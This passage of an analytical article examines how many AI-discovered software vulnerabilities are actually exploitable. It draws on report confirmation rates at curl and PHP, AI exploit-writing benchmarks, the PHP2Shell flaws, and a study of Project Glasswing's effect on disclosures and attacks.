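2. It gives control and not only a crash. A crash stops the program, while control lets the attacker decide what the program does next.
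3. It survives the system's protections. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses and refuse to run data as code, and browsers confine risky work to restricted processes.
4. It exists in common configurations. A flaw in an option that nobody turns on is of little use.

An attacker can do damage without taking control of a system. The OpenBSD flaw could take a server offline, and Heartbleed leaked secret keys. The protections in the third test also do little against a flaw like Log4Shell, where the program was working as its developers had designed it.

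An attacker who can't use a flaw on its own may be able to use it in combination with another. The Firefox image flaw, for example, was useful only to someone who had already taken over the restricted process. Judging flaws one at a time therefore misses some of the danger.

### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose a project receives 1,000 vulnerability reports. Every percentage in this table is an assumption and applies only to the flaws that passed the steps above it.

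| Step | Share that pass | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers confirm a real vulnerability | 50% (assumed) | 500 |
| An attacker can reach it | 50% (assumed) | 250 |
| It gives control and not only a crash | 40% (assumed) | 100 |
| It survives the system's protections | 30% (assumed) | 30 |
| It exists in common configurations | 50% (assumed) | 15 |

This leaves 15 usable flaws, or 1.5% of the reports and 3% of the confirmed vulnerabilities. Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference because the five shares are multiplied together. If each share were a fifth higher, 37 flaws would be left, and if each were a fifth lower, five would be.

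### How many reports do maintainers confirm?

About 5% of the reports that curl received in 2025 described real vulnerabilities. By April 2026, Stenberg put the share at 15 to 16%, at or above its 2024 level, even though almost every report now involved AI. Curl was also receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, so it was confirming roughly six times as many vulnerabilities.

A reported flaw may be a real bug without being a vulnerability. In the automated scan of curl in November 2026, the maintainers confirmed five of the 45 findings as vulnerabilities and judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs. The remaining four were wrong or described no bug.

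PHP, a language for building websites, had a similar confirmation rate. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) counts 15 CVE records published between July and mid-October 2026 and 106 reports closed without one. That would be a confirmation rate of 12%, but the 106 include duplicates, some of which may have been correct. Other closed reports came from fuzzers that ran PHP in ways no real website does.

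At the other extreme, all 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic sent to Mozilla were real. Finders who test their results before sending them will have a larger share confirmed, so these rates partly reflect how carefully finders check their reports.

Most of curl's confirmed vulnerabilities are minor. As of May 2026, every one found in the previous few years was rated Low or Medium, and the last one rated High dated from October 2023. The single flaw Mythos found in its first scan was also low severity, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

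Other projects have reported more serious flaws than curl. In late 2025, wolfSSL, which makes the encryption library of the same name, disclosed eight low- or medium-severity vulnerabilities in one release. By the spring of 2026, it disclosed 22 in a single release, including ten rated High and one rated Critical. Curl's mild severity ratings are therefore a poor guide to what AI tools will find in other heavily used code.

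### Turning known flaws into attacks

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites a test of how often AI models can write a working exploit for a known flaw. The test used 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript). Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of them (17%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%).

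These rates correspond roughly to the control and protection steps in the example, where the assumed shares multiply to 12%. Using 17% instead would leave about 22 usable flaws out of 1,000 reports.

The rate was much lower in Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, where ten of Mythos Preview's roughly 600 crashes, or 1.7%, gave it full control. At that rate, an attacker could use only two of the remaining flaws. The test counted every crash, however minor, and the 898 known flaws may have been easier to exploit than average.

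A failed attempt doesn't prove that a flaw is unusable. In a US government test, Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the attack goals, GPT-5.5 achieved 40.7% and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, achieved 21.4%. The targets were the same, so the differences reflect the attacker's skill. All three models date from the spring and early summer of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

### The PHP problem that nobody could exploit

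On October 21, 2026, the PHP project fixed two critical vulnerabilities that could let a stranger run code on a web server. Nearly 70% of websites use PHP, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline that day.

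The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of these flaws in 2024, while fixing a problem found in PHP's first outside security audit in years. The developer saw that PHP could mishandle its memory when a request used up its allowance. The security team could imagine an attack but couldn't find a way to carry one out, and other problems had a clearer impact.

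The memory problem was also hard to fix. Each solution risked breaking existing software, creating new ways to crash servers, or requiring code changes in many extensions. The team made decisions by consensus, and few of its members knew that part of PHP well enough to help. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

On July 30, 2026, the security company Calif began an audit of PHP. Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. On August 11, one of Calif's researchers reported that an attacker could use the same memory problem to run code. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz did so on August 24. Fixing it then became the foundation's top security priority.

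Accounts differ on how old the flaws are. Wiz's researchers, whom Sabin quotes, said both had existed for decades but that exploiting them took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". TWiT's *Major PHP Vulnerability* (2026) dates the exposure of servers with default settings to 2012. Both accounts could be right, because faulty code can be older than the change that lets attackers use it.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the two PHP2Shell flaws to October 17, four days before the fix. But the mass attacks that many people feared hadn't happened by October 27, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026), even though both flaws had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10.

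One reason was that attackers had to adapt their methods to each kind of target. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, writes that one company counted at least six successful attacks and another reported 24 compromised firewalls. The attacker who compromised the firewalls had tailored an exploit to one type of firewall and still needed a separate Linux flaw to gain full control. A flaw can therefore pass all four tests and still take a lot of work to use.

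PHP probably had more such flaws. On November 19, the project fixed seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix for the October flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### What a low rating means

The memory problem in PHP was just as dangerous in 2024 as in 2026, but the people who assessed it then didn't know how to exploit it. A low rating often means only that nobody has yet shown anything worse, so it reflects the assessor's skill and time. The security executive Michael Leland told Sabin that defenders have always relied on the gap between "vulnerable" and "exploitable" for time to make repairs, and that this gap is shrinking.

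Skilled assessors also lower ratings. PHP's security team uses an AI model to check whether the impact claimed in a report is real, and curl's maintainers reduced the one Medium finding in the November scan to Low. Better assessment should make ratings more accurate, but it isn't clear whether ratings will rise or fall on average. The share of CVE records rated High or Critical may be rising partly because finders have become better at demonstrating harm.

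Mistaken low ratings matter more when projects act on them. Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked people to report Low and Medium vulnerabilities in public, and it keeps only High and Critical ones private until the fix is out. This is reasonable for an overworked team. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that curl was receiving more than one security report a day. But if the team underrates a flaw, as PHP's did, attackers can study it before users have a fix. Nobody knows how often that will happen, and we can't tell from one PHP case how common such mistakes are.

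### Project Glasswing and the attacks that followed

If the flaws that AI systems find were typically easy to exploit, disclosing many more of them should lead to more attacks. Mosk tested this using Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected firms early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 so they could search their own and open-source software for flaws.

The study follows the 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic's terms barred them from its models throughout the period. Mosk compared how disclosures changed in the two groups from the six months before the launch to the six months after. Any difference between those changes should be due to access to the model, provided disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both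 groups.

That condition is hard to check. The Chinese firms were smaller, disclosed fewer flaws and followed stricter national rules on disclosure. They also had Chinese AI models, so the study measures the effect of having Mythos instead of other tools. In the condition's favor, the two groups showed no clear difference in trend before the firms got access, and the study found no effect when it tested a false launch date one year earlier.

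Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, such as banks, chipmakers and security companies. They resemble the Glasswing firms more closely, but some may have gained access when the program expanded in June, so that comparison ends in May.

| Change at the Glasswing firms | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
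| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6% (not significant) |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7% (not significant) | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when published | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |

The main result is that disclosures more than doubled while the share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. The rise in disclosures is much smaller in the second comparison, partly because that comparison covers only the first two months and the effect grew later. The fall in exploitation within a month is statistically significant only in the comparison with Chinese firms, and Mosk calls it "suggestive rather than established".

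High-impact vulnerabilities increased about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as flaws that a crash reveals. Before it got access, the average Glasswing firm published about four vulnerabilities a month that its own staff had found, and afterward it published 32.

Outside researchers also changed where they searched. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. If that continues, AI tools could increase scrutiny even of software whose owners haven't searched it.

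Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers used within three months. If disclosures rise by 120% and the number exploited stays the same, the share exploited falls by about 55%, so most of the two-thirds drop may come from adding unexploited flaws to the total. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks, but the counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

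A separate count by the security company VulnCheck supports this. It linked 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them (1.3%), roughly the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the report, is quoted in The Next Web calling AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

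If 3% of confirmed vulnerabilities were usable, as in the earlier example, VulnCheck's figure would mean that attackers used a little under half of the usable ones. The two usable flaws implied by Anthropic's test would be only 0.4% of confirmed vulnerabilities. That is less than the share attackers actually used, so the rate is probably too low for published vulnerabilities in general.

### Unknown to attackers, or missing from the records?

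One reading of Mosk's result is that attackers hadn't found the added flaws before disclosure and didn't try to use them afterward. A standard scoring system gave these flaws about the same predicted chance of attack as earlier ones, so they didn't look unusually safe. The number of flaws with public exploit code also rose in step with disclosures, relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Attackers may already have had enough good flaws and too little time to use more.

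Alternatively, attackers may have used some of the added flaws without anyone recording it. The catalogs give the date an attack became public, which can be long after it began. For exploited flaws in Chinese products, the first public evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after disclosure, compared with the same day for the Glasswing firms. That makes a one-month window unreliable for the main comparison group, in which only eight flaws had known attacks within three months.

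A month is short even for other software. Among flaws that attackers used, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days a year earlier, according to VulnCheck figures reported by Joos (2026). However, Lbath and colleagues saw no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack in the records they studied.

The method of discovery also affects whether the records show an attack. Defenders discover many zero-days by catching someone using them, so those flaws enter the catalogs as exploited on the day of disclosure. When an AI system finds a flaw by reading code, it finds no attack to report, even if someone has been quietly using the flaw for years. More AI-assisted discovery would therefore lower the share of flaws recorded as zero-days, even if attackers had known about some of the added flaws.

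The records are better evidence of what happened after disclosure, when defenders knew what to look for, but are much weaker evidence that attackers hadn't known about the flaws beforehand. If attackers had rushed to use the added flaws after disclosure, at least some of the increase should have appeared within three months. Mosk found the same pattern using only the US government's catalog, which depends less on reports from any one company.

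Attackers don't use every flaw they could, so neither reading gives the number of exploitable flaws. An unused flaw may become more attractive once projects have fixed the others.

A better test would be whether zero-day attacks on the Glasswing firms' products eventually become less frequent. If defenders are removing flaws that attackers would otherwise have found, attackers should have fewer to use. Mosk expects any decline to take time, since attackers had probably developed most of the exploits they used between April and September before the launch. The firms together also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in the first six months.
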